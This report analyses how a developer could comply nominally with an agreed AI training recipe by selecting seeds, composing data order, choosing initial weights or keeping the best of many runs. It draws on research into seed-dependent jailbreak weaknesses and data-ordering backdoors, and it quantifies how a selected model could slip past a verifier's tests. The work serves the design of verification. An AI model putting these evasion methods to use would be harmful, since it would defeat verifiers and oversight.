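# Choosing seeds and data order within an agreed AI training recipe

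## What a training recipe fixes and what it leaves to the developer

A training recipe is a written specification of the data, the learning program, the program's settings and the number of steps used to make an AI model. Developers write recipes for their own use, but two states or two companies could also agree on one. They might promise each other that every model they build will go through the same safety training, such as training to refuse help with cyber-attacks, and describe that training in enough detail that each can check the other. The party that trains the model is the developer, and the party that checks is the verifier.

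Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked out a version of this arrangement in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of copies of the model saved from the start of training to the end. The intended users include governments, since countries that build militarily significant AI may not trust each other's claims about it.

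A recipe does not fully determine the finished model, because training uses random numbers and different numbers produce a somewhat different model. A developer that dislikes the safety training it agreed to can look for a result it prefers, perhaps without departing from the text. This is nominal compliance, in which the training that produced the released model followed every written step, but the developer used whatever the text leaves open to steer the outcome.

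### Agreements and laws in December 2026

No agreement or law in force in early December 2026 appears to prescribe a training recipe, so the question concerns possible future rules.

The closest thing AI developers have to a common rulebook is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments: internal controls that monitor models, a team to oversee those controls, an outside assessor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not specify a single method of testing models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, nor does it specify one for training them. The dates that the White House announced on 3 December concern auditors and "minimum internal standards" for the controls, according to CNA's *US administration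 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Between states there is less. In November President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could give no details of their content, timing or application. The dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. A France-led declaration, which Japan, Norway and Canada endorsed alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, covers risk management and the sharing of information, and it too is non-binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

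European Union law comes closer because it is binding and mentions training. The documentation that the AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose models includes the training process, its methods and the key design choices (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The form, in a copy hosted by the vendor Dastra, has a field for "a general description of the main steps or stages". According to IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, the EU's AI Office sees the answers meant for it only on request. Providers must therefore describe a recipe they chose themselves, and they could probably fill in that field without mentioning any random seeds.

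A binding American recipe also does not look close. No federal law requires developers even to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong standalone AI bill would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a presidential veto.

### How training works

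For example, two parties agree to train a safety filter, a neural network that sorts requests to a chatbot into harmless and dangerous ones. They agree on 10,000 labelled requests and on the program. Their recipe's only instruction about the training itself is to "shuffle the data and train for three epochs".

The network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Before training they hold random values, the initial weights, and the filter's answers are worthless. The program then takes a small group of requests, a batch, of say 100. It lets the network classify them and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers were on average. It also computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. Then it takes the next batch. The procedure is stochastic gradient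 descent, and nearly all modern training uses some variant of it. In the notation of Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, slightly simplified, one update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where θₖ stands for the weights before update k, Lₖ for the average loss on batch k, ∇Lₖ for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

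One pass through all 10,000 requests is an epoch, which takes 100 updates with batches of 100. A run, meaning one full execution of the recipe, lasts three epochs and so takes 300 updates. During the run, the program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. On a larger scale, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 for 18,000 updates, with batches of 491,520 tokens (fragments of words). This came to slightly less than one epoch, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates.

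The order of the data matters because the program computes each gradient at the weights left by earlier batches. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, there are two examples, 2 and 6, and each update moves the weight halfway towards the current example. In the order 2, 6, the weight goes to 1 and then to 3.5. In the order 6, 2, it goes to 3 and then to 2.5. If the weight starts at 4 instead, the order 2, 6 ends at 4.5. The data, the update rule and the number of steps are the same in all three cases. In this toy model, the influence of the starting point halves with every update and would soon fade. But a real network has many different settings of its weights that fit the data about equally well, and the starting point and the order can affect which one it reaches.

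Developers shuffle training data so that every batch has the same chance of coming next. The gradient of a batch then equals, on average, the gradient over the whole training set, although the gradient of any single batch can point in a quite different direction. The theory of stochastic gradient descent assumes this kind of random sampling, but Shumailov and colleagues remark that in practice the randomness is "rarely tested or enforced".

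The randomness in a training run comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that computes a long, random-looking sequence from a short number called the seed. The same seed in the same generator always gives the same sequence, so one seed, or a handful, can determine the initial weights, the shuffle and every other "random" choice of a run.

Developers train a chatbot in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Safety fine-tuning continues from those weights, with the same kind of update, on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person, a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The model usually draws its answers partly at random, so the training data at this stage also depend on chance. Choi and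 colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because nobody knows the data in advance.

### What the text leaves open

Recipes usually fix the data, the code, the network design, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates or epochs. That is enough for another team to train a comparable model, but not the same one. To reproduce a run, Choi and colleagues say a verifier also needs the random seeds and possibly details of the software and hardware, none of which the filter recipe contains.

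| Choice | What it affects | Under "shuffle the data and train for three epochs" |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Initial weights, shuffle and all other draws | Any number will do |
| Shuffling method | Whether each epoch has a new order | One shuffle used three times fits the words, and so do three fresh shuffles |
| Dropout masks | Which parts of the network sit out an update | Open, unless the agreed code settles it |
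| Hardware | Rounding in the arithmetic | Any chips |
| Restarts | Where training resumes after a fault, and with which seed | No mention |
| Released checkpoint | Which saved copy goes into use | Presumably the last one |

Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each update, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. The mask is the list of units that are off. Hardware matters because chips round their results, and many chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one execution to the next. Choi and colleagues treat this noise as irreducible and say that no two training runs return exactly the same final weights, even with identical settings. Long runs sometimes crash or go wrong, and engineers then restart from an earlier checkpoint. Forbidding restarts would therefore be impractical, but allowing them without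 conditions lets the developer train several continuations, or branches, from the same checkpoint.

Even if the developer must declare its seed in a full record of the run, it can still choose which seed to use. The verifier learns which seed the developer used, but not why it used that seed or how many others it tried first, because a transcript of one run does not cover what the developer did outside that run.

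### Three routes to a preferred model

The first route is to select among honest runs. The developer trains the filter twenty times with twenty seeds, tests the results on the requests it cares about, releases the filter it likes best and deletes the other nineteen. It shuffles the data and trains for three epochs in every run, so it breaks no written rule. Requiring a random seed would not change this, provided that the developer drew all twenty at random. A limit on the number of runs, such as "train once and release the result", would catch it, as would a duty to declare every run. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the dataset, but let the developer mix in a 32-bit number of its own choosing so that it can run several experiments.

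A more ambitious approach is to compose the data order directly, instead of searching for a seed that gives a favourable shuffle. The developer arranges the requests so that successive updates push the filter towards the behaviour it wants. This offers far more options than choosing a seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a given generator can produce at most that many shuffles, whereas the number of possible orders of 10,000 requests has 35,660 digits. Shumailov and colleagues report that an attacker who controls only the order can damage a classifier or even plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

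Whether the developer thereby breaks the filter recipe depends on the word "shuffle". In ordinary usage it means putting things in random order, so an order that somebody composed is a violation. This is hard to prove because a fair shuffle could have produced any order. A verifier that sees only the order has little evidence unless the pattern is conspicuous, such as all the dangerous requests coming at the end. If the parties had instead written "train on every example three times", the developer would not have broken the recipe.

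Shumailov and colleagues distinguish attacks that rearrange batches or examples from attacks that replace them. After rearrangement, each example still appears once per pass, whereas replacement causes some examples to repeat and others never to appear. Replacement therefore violates an instruction to train for "three epochs", since an epoch is one pass through the whole set. Rearrangement violates only the instruction to shuffle.

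The developer's remaining option is to choose the random numbers directly. It might shuffle the data honestly but design the initial weights instead of drawing them from a generator. Choi and colleagues describe an attack like this from earlier work, in which the attacker picks a supposedly random starting point close to the model it wants to end with. They say statistical tests of randomness are loose enough for an adversary to exploit this choice. They were concerned about a forged transcript that hides the true training data, but a developer seeking only nominal compliance doesn't need to forge anything, because it actually trains from the initial weights it chose.

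The filter recipe does not mention initial weights, so this developer also breaks no written rule, unless the agreed code includes the step that draws them. A clause such as "draw the initial weights at random" would forbid writing them by hand, but the weights themselves may show no sign of the breach. The parties can do better by naming the generator and requiring the developer to declare the seed. The verifier can then compute the initial weights and compare them with the developer's. Weights written by hand will almost certainly fail this comparison. The developer can then only try one seed after another until the generator produces weights it likes, and it can do this as long as it chooses the seed.

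## How much models trained by the same recipe differ

Trying different seeds helps a developer only if the resulting models differ in something it cares about. If the developer trains twenty safety filters with different seeds and they all let the same requests through, it gains nothing by choosing among them.

An average can hide such differences. Suppose two filters each catch 90 of 100 dangerous requests but miss a different ten. Both would meet an agreement's requirement of a 90% catch rate, and a developer that wants a particular kind of request to get through could pick the filter that misses it. How much seeds change the average is therefore a separate question from how much they change particular behaviours.

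### Which jailbreaks work

The most direct evidence on safety behaviour comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for example as a role play, to get past a chatbot's refusal training.

Chang and colleagues took 75 models with one billion weights each from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models. The models had been pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. The pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. They fine-tuned it on example answers, some of them refusals, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. They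 post-trained each model twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 chatbots.

Every chatbot answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts twenty times, and a separate model, WildGuard, judged which answers were refusals. If a chatbot fails to refuse a prompt in 5 of its 20 answers, its non-refusal rate on that prompt is 0.25. A chatbot's 3,212 rates form its profile. Chang and colleagues compared chatbots by the correlation of their profiles, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt and 0 if they are unrelated.

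Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. To remove this noise, Chang and colleagues used an old correction from psychology:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐρᵦ)

Here r is the raw correlation between models a and b, and ρₐ and ρᵦ are their reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how well two profiles computed from separate halves of its answers agree. For example, chatbots from the same pretraining run on the main dataset had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Both models' reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984.

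The table gives results over all 25 datasets. The third column takes the prompts where one model fails to refuse in at least nine of ten attempts, and gives the share where the other model does too. The last column covers 91 attack templates, which are standard disguises that fit many different requests.

| What two chatbots share | Corrected correlation | Near-certain jailbreaks that carry over | Same best template |
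|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% of pairs |
| Dataset only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The gap between chatbots from the same pretraining run and those from different runs appeared in all 25 datasets. An agreement that fixed the pretraining data and the safety training would therefore still have allowed most of the variation that Chang and colleagues found in which jailbreaks work.

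Different runs still share many weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of the prompts that worked best on one chatbot worked 93% as often on a chatbot from another pretraining run on the same dataset. Some templates are strong and some requests are easy to refuse, whatever the seed. After the researchers subtracted both effects on the 1,212 prompts built from templates, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The seed therefore matters most for how well a particular template works with a particular request. A developer choosing a seed so that a model will answer one narrow kind of question would be selecting on this interaction.

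Profiles are also distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one of the two chatbots from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and tried to match the other to it by its profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 98% were still correct with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A verifier could perhaps use this test to check whether a released model descends from the pretraining run the developer declared. But both chatbots in each pair had the same post-training procedure, so the method may fail if the developer fine-tunes its model differently.

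The main weakness of the study is its judge, WildGuard. In an audit of 383 answers, human annotators counted about 30% as non-refusals, and WildGuard counted about 55%. Errors like these could inflate the agreement between chatbots from the same run, because they write nearly identical answers. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four chatbots by hand. On their labels, the correlation between chatbots from the same run was still 0.156 higher than between the others, compared with 0.203 higher on WildGuard's labels. The 95% interval for the difference on the human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction looks right but the size is uncertain.

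### How far the average moves

Chang and colleagues also computed how often each chatbot failed to refuse across all the jailbreak prompts. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, and the interval for the dataset's share runs from 12% to 70%. By the central estimates, a recipe that fixes the dataset still leaves about half of the variance.

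Half of the variance amounts to a small difference in percentage points. After correction for the judge's errors, the overall rate ranged from 21% to 36% across the 150 chatbots. On the main dataset, the researchers trained twelve chatbots from three pretraining seeds and four post-training seeds, and their corrected rates ranged from 27.3% to 30.1%. A developer that trained all twelve and released the most compliant one would have ended up less than three points above the least compliant. The gap may be somewhat larger on other datasets. By the judge's uncorrected count, the twelve spanned 4.9 points, and a single chatbot typically lay 3.4 points from its dataset's average across all 25 datasets.

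Rates on individual test sets can vary more. In a side experiment with OLMo 2, an open language model with one billion weights, Chang and colleagues ran the DPO stage with three different seeds, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. The refusal rate differed between seeds by 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points, depending on the test set. The largest difference was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the three models refused 29.7%, 30.9% and 37.3%. A repeat with the same seeds stayed within 1.6 points of the original on every test set, so measurement noise cannot explain the spread.

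Trying another post-training seed also takes much less compute than trying another pretraining seed. Post-training one of the DataDecide models took about 30 GPU-hours, while pretraining it took roughly 745. With the compute for one more pretraining run, the developer could have done about 25 post-training runs. These would have moved the model's scores on particular test sets by several points but left its pattern of weaknesses almost unchanged.

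Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reported a larger spread in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions left out. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds and tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four epochs, the share of these requests that the model fulfilled (its harmfulness score) ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

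The seed may not account for all of those nine points. The models in this comparison sampled their answers partly at random, and with 440 requests this randomness has a standard deviation of up to two points. Nine points was also the widest range among twenty combinations of model, dataset and number of epochs. This fine-tuning eroded refusals as a side effect, whereas an agreed recipe would train for them. Still, refusal may well vary more between seeds when nothing in the training data reinforces it.

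### Rerunning the same seed

Chang and colleagues also tested whether training again with the same seed gives the same model. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more with the original code, data and seed. The initial weights were bit-for-bit identical. The two reruns used the same type of chip and the same software, but the original model had been trained on different hardware and with partly different software.

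After post-training, chatbots from the two reruns correlated with those from the original at 0.839 and 0.842, and with each other at 0.851, for an average of 0.844. On the same dataset, the correlation was 0.814 between chatbots from different pretraining seeds and 0.985 between chatbots from the same pretraining run. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth of the difference between those two figures.

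The change of hardware explains little of this, since the two reruns also differed from each other. The likely cause is hardware nondeterminism, the small rounding differences between executions of the same program. In a separate test of the first hundred updates, the weights of runs with the same seed differed by a few millionths of their size after one update. Each run then computed its gradients at slightly different weights, and the difference grew to about 2% by update 100. At the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between two models trained from different seeds.

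Chang and colleagues also made two runs that shared only one of the two things a seed determines, the initial weights or the data order. Pairs with the same initial weights but a different data order correlated at 0.822, as did pairs with the same order but different initial weights. Pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. On this evidence, sharing either one alone had no measurable effect on whether two runs failed on the same jailbreaks. But all these comparisons start from only two of the original pretraining runs, and the stated intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs.

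Post-training was far more repeatable. The researchers post-trained twelve chatbots a second time with the same seeds, changing only how the work was spread over the chips. The corrected correlation between each chatbot and its repeat averaged 0.9999. Post-training is much shorter and starts from a model whose behaviour is mostly settled, so small rounding differences probably grow less.

This weakens any rule that relies on the seed alone. Suppose the agreement assigns the developer one seed. Unless the parties also make the arithmetic reproducible, the developer can pretrain again with that seed, get a model with noticeably different weaknesses, and choose between the two. The records of both runs would show the correct seed. In a short fine-tuning of a fixed pretrained model, however, the seed nearly determined how the chatbot behaved.

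The effect also occurs outside language models. For the 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times with the same seeds, software and type of chip. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. They also surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 84% were unaware or unsure that software and hardware could cause any variation.

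### Differences that appear only later

Tests midway through training may also fail to show how two models will differ at the end. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six branches from one partly pretrained checkpoint of OLMo 2. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web text or harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. This was about 1% as much text as the model had already seen. All six branches then went through identical fine-tuning and DPO.

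After the fine-tuning, the branches scored within about one point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions, so a verifier that tested the web and safety branches then would have judged them equivalent. The DPO stage rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety, so every branch refused less often after it. Averaged over three test sets, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch.

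Lu and colleagues produced this difference by giving the branches different data, which a recipe with a fixed dataset forbids, and not by changing random seeds. But they also trained two branches on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusal fell by 34.8 points during DPO in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by 50.7 points in the branch trained on it first. The other two test sets showed the same pattern. A recipe that lists the data but does not fix the order would allow both branches.

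The effect shrank with longer pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the 500 million tokens after 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion, the safety branch's advantage over the web branch fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The relative size of the final portion seems to matter, because a much smaller portion had almost no effect on the early checkpoint either. A developer that controls the order of all its pretraining data could put a larger portion at the end, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether 1% of a very long run would restore the effect.

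The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the branches' answers were.

### Earlier work on test scores and behaviour

By 2019, researchers knew that models with similar scores could behave differently. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the data order and the initial weights of the small classifier added to BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

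McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models used the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The standard test contained too few such sentences for the difference to show in the score. A developer could have chosen a model that takes the shortcut or one that mostly avoids it, and a verifier with only the standard test would have had no reason to object.

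However, the models performed fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of trick sentences, so the variation was concentrated in the sixth. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the 100 models form two groups, one relying on sentence structure and the other on shared words. The two groups sit in separate regions of the space of possible weights. If a recipe produces a few distinct types of model like this, a handful of runs may be enough to get the desired type.

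Some of the measured difference between runs comes from which questions happen to be in the test set. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. For the smaller BERT, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but they estimated that it would be only 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the larger one, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences between runs. A developer that chose among runs of the smaller model by test score would therefore mostly be selecting runs that happened to suit that test set.

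All of these experiments started from a single pretrained model. MultiBERTs (Sellam and colleagues, 2022) provided BERT models from many pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned with several seeds. Chang and colleagues, reviewing such collections, note that a new pretraining seed changed the answers on ordinary tasks less than a new fine-tuning seed did, though it did shift measures of bias. They found the reverse for jailbreaks. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning BERT for a task adds a classifier with random initial weights, whereas their post-training added no new weights.

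In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues extended this to models that generate text, as chatbots do. They added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and compared test performance, internal representations and how training progressed. They concluded that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. This fits the small spread in averages found elsewhere, but none of these models had learned to refuse anything, so they could not show whether refusals vary between seeds.

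### What is unknown about frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a frontier model. Chang and colleagues' chatbots had at most one billion weights, and the largest model in Fraser and colleagues' study had about seven billion. On the main dataset, the gap in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These three sizes are too small and too close together to be good evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

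Cost is an obstacle because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues mention one project that pretrained ten models from different seeds. Each model had seven billion weights and took about 15,000 GPU-hours, but the project did not train them to refuse requests.

The spread at frontier scale could be smaller or larger. More thorough safety training might push refusal of plainly harmful requests so close to 100% that seeds can hardly change the average. Reinforcement learning could widen the spread, because the training data themselves then depend on chance. Chang and colleagues stopped before that stage. Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two of their branches, using arithmetic problems. The standard deviation of the loss of refusals between seeds was then about three points, compared with less than one under DPO, but this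 is weak evidence because they used only three seeds and one small model.

A frontier developer could learn much more by repeating its own fine-tuning a few times. It would then know how much it can gain from selection, but the verifier would not know this unless the agreement requires the developer to share the results.

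## Repeating the recipe and keeping the preferred run

Suppose the two parties' filter recipe now specifies the data, the code, the random generator and the number of updates. The developer must hand over a full record of the run, including the seed, but may still choose the seed. It wants a filter that passes the verifier's test but often lets through questions about attacking power station control software, which the test does not cover.

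The developer trains the filter 100 times with 100 different seeds, following the recipe exactly. It tests each filter on a few hundred questions about power stations and counts how many get through. Then it releases the filter with the highest count, deletes the other 99, and gives the verifier the record of the released filter's run as if there had been no others.

Everything in that record is genuine. The seed produces the declared initial weights, the data are the agreed data, and a verifier that repeats the run will get the declared filter, apart from rounding differences. The only false claim is that no other runs took place, and the developer does not even have to make that claim if the agreement does not require it to report the number of runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) points out the same problem with fine-tuned commercial models, where whoever runs the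 training sees every run, including the discarded ones, while the customer sees a single model.

### How often a wanted outcome turns up

Let p be the probability that one honest run has the property the developer wants, such as letting through more than a quarter of the power-station questions. One run lacks the property with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one run has it is therefore

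P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

If each run has a probability p = 1% of success, ten runs give the developer a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 runs give 63%, and 299 runs give 95%. The developer can also stop at the first success, which takes 1/p runs on average, or 100 in this case.

The upper limit np holds for any rule the developer uses to choose among its runs, even if the runs are not independent. It is most useful for rare outcomes. If the outcome has a 1% chance in each run, the limit is 10% for ten runs, which is close to the exact figure, but 100% for 100 runs, which rules nothing out.

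Some failures are much more common than 1%. Choi, Kang and Ahn fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 2,000 examples to detect answers that a chatbot had made up. Most runs reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance level. About one run in five fell below the researchers' performance threshold, and several of these were close to chance. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one failure 89% of the time. A safety filter that failed this badly would not pass any serious test, so the developer needs a narrower failure and may have to train many filters to learn how rare it is.

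### How far the best run lies from the average

Many properties are a matter of degree, such as the share of power-station questions that get through. Suppose this share follows a normal distribution across honest runs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest value among n runs is then, on average,

μ + mₙσ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

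| Runs | Chance of at least one success if p = 1% | Expected best run (mₙ), in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 3.85 |

The last column grows slowly and never exceeds √(2 ln n). If honest filters let through 10% of the power-station questions on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer can expect the best of ten runs to let through 13.1%, the best of 100 to let through 15.0% and the best of 1,000 to let through 16.5%. The first ten runs add about three points, and the next 990 add only slightly more than that.

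An experiment with 10,000 seeds gives some support to the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Each run took 30 seconds, so all 10,000 took about 83 hours on one GPU. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best seed reached 90.83%, 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst reached 89.01%, 4.4 below it. The formula predicts 3.85 in each direction.

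Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained models with 50 seeds each on ImageNet, a much larger collection of pictures. Each model's best run was 2.1 to 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, and the formula predicts 2.25. The standard deviations were about 0.1 points, smaller than on CIFAR-10. Picard thinks this experiment understates the effect of the seed, because all 50 runs of a model started from the same pretrained weights.

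When a recipe's runs fall into separate groups, the formula with p is the right one, not the normal formula. For example, most of Choi, Kang and Ahn's detectors either worked well or failed, and almost none scored near the mean, which lay between the two groups.

A developer can also overestimate its gain, because it selects on the measured rate rather than the true one. If the two correlate at r across runs, the expected true gain is r times mₙσ. In the example, measuring a rate near 10% with 300 questions gives a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so r is about 0.76. The best of 100 filters would then exceed the average by 3.8 points rather than 5.0. With 3,000 questions, the gain would rise to 4.8 points.

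*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) documents a case of this shortfall. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state. The researchers trained probes with several seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on one set of data. On separate test data, its loss was lower than the middling seed's by 0.008 on average, with a median improvement of only 0.003. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had chosen. A developer that knows exactly which behaviour it wants would probably have a smaller shortfall, since it can write as many test questions as it likes.

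### When a test would notice

The verifier's test measures something else, such as the share of ordinary dangerous requests that get through. If this tested rate correlates with the hidden one at ρ across honest runs, selection on the hidden rate also raises the tested rate, on average by

ρ × mₙ

standard deviations of the tested rate. If ρ is zero, the test score of the released filter looks like that of any honest run.

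The table shows what happens when the developer selects from 100 runs. The verifier knows how honest filters score and rejects any filter whose tested rate falls in the worst 5%. The rejection rates are approximate and are based on the assumption that the two rates follow a joint normal distribution.

| Correlation between hidden and tested rate (ρ) | Average shift in the tested rate | Chance of rejection |
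|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 standard deviations | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 85% |

A fixed pass mark catches less. If honestly trained filters normally clear it by five standard deviations, a filter selected to score two standard deviations lower will still pass comfortably. The shift may also be small in absolute terms. The hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained all scored within 1.2 points of each other on the standard test, so choosing among them could not have changed that score by more than 1.2 points.

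A verifier that sees many releases from the same developer has a better chance of detecting selection, because the shifts are all in the same direction. Over k releases, the average shift is ρ mₙ √k standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3 and selection from 100 runs each time, ten releases give 2.4 standard errors, which would be suspicious. But the verifier must know how honest runs score, and may have to repeat the recipe many times to find out.

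A developer that knows the test can avoid shifting the tested rate, on average, by choosing the filter whose hidden rate is furthest above what its tested rate predicts, instead of the one whose hidden rate is highest overall. Under the same assumptions, this raises the hidden rate by √(1 − ρ²) × mₙ standard deviations. With 100 runs, the gain would be 2.39 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.09 at a correlation of 0.9. A test that closely tracks the hidden behaviour would therefore remove a little over half of the gain. Keeping the test questions secret would make this harder, since the developer could only guess which filters will do well on them.

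### What selection cannot produce

Selection makes the released model more extreme in ways that honest runs already differ, but it cannot supply behaviour that honest runs practically never have. Suppose the developer wants a backdoor that makes the filter allow any request containing a particular string of twenty random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings. Even if an honest filter reacted this way to a billion billion of them, the chance that the chosen string was among them would be about one in 20 billion. By the limit np, the chance of getting the backdoor in at least one of a million runs would be at most one in 20,000.

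This argument depends on the string being arbitrary, because then nothing in training would make the filter react to it more than to any other string. No experiment could establish such a small probability directly. If some behaviour never appeared in 10,000 honest runs, as many as Picard made, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below 0.03%.

The result changes if the developer will accept a trigger it did not choose in advance. Any finished filter probably misses some odd phrasings, and the developer can search for them. Many such weaknesses are specific to one pretraining run, as Chang and colleagues found for jailbreaks. A developer that knows its model's peculiar weaknesses has something close to a private key, although it never planted one. A single run is enough for this, but choosing among several lets the developer keep the model whose weaknesses are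 most useful.

The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of properties the developer wants together. If three independent properties each occur in 10% of runs, all three occur together in 0.1%, so the developer needs 1,000 runs on average to get them. With 1,000 runs, it could also choose whether the model has each of roughly ten properties, provided that each occurs in about half of honest runs.

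### What it costs

Repeating the whole training run is the most compute-intensive way to select a model. A developer can instead pretrain once, save the checkpoint and train many branches from it, each with a different seed for the safety training. For Chang and colleagues' small models, a new full run takes about 775 GPU-hours and a new branch about 30.

The branches, however, cover only part of the spread between full runs. If the recipe fixes the dataset, then by their estimates 63% of the remaining variance in how often a chatbot fails to refuse comes from the pretraining run and 37% from the post-training seed. The standard deviation between branches is then √0.37, or 0.61, times the standard deviation between full runs. The best of 100 branches therefore gains 0.61 × 2.51, or 1.53, full-run standard deviations.

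| Plan | GPU-hours | Expected gain, in standard deviations between full runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 full runs | 7,750 | 1.54 |
| 100 full runs | 77,500 | 2.51 |
| 1 pretraining run, 100 branches | 3,745 | 1.53 |
| 10 full runs, then 100 new branches from the best | 10,750 | 2.50 |

One pretraining run with 100 branches gains as much as ten full runs and uses about half the compute. The plan in the last row does nearly as well as 100 full runs and uses a seventh of the compute. Choosing the best of ten finished chatbots gains 0.97 (0.63 × 1.54) from the differences between pretraining runs, and the 100 branches then add 1.53.

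These gains are only illustrative, since the variance shares have wide intervals and concern the overall failure rate. If the developer wants a particular pattern of weaknesses, branches help much less, because chatbots from the same pretraining run fail on almost the same jailbreaks.

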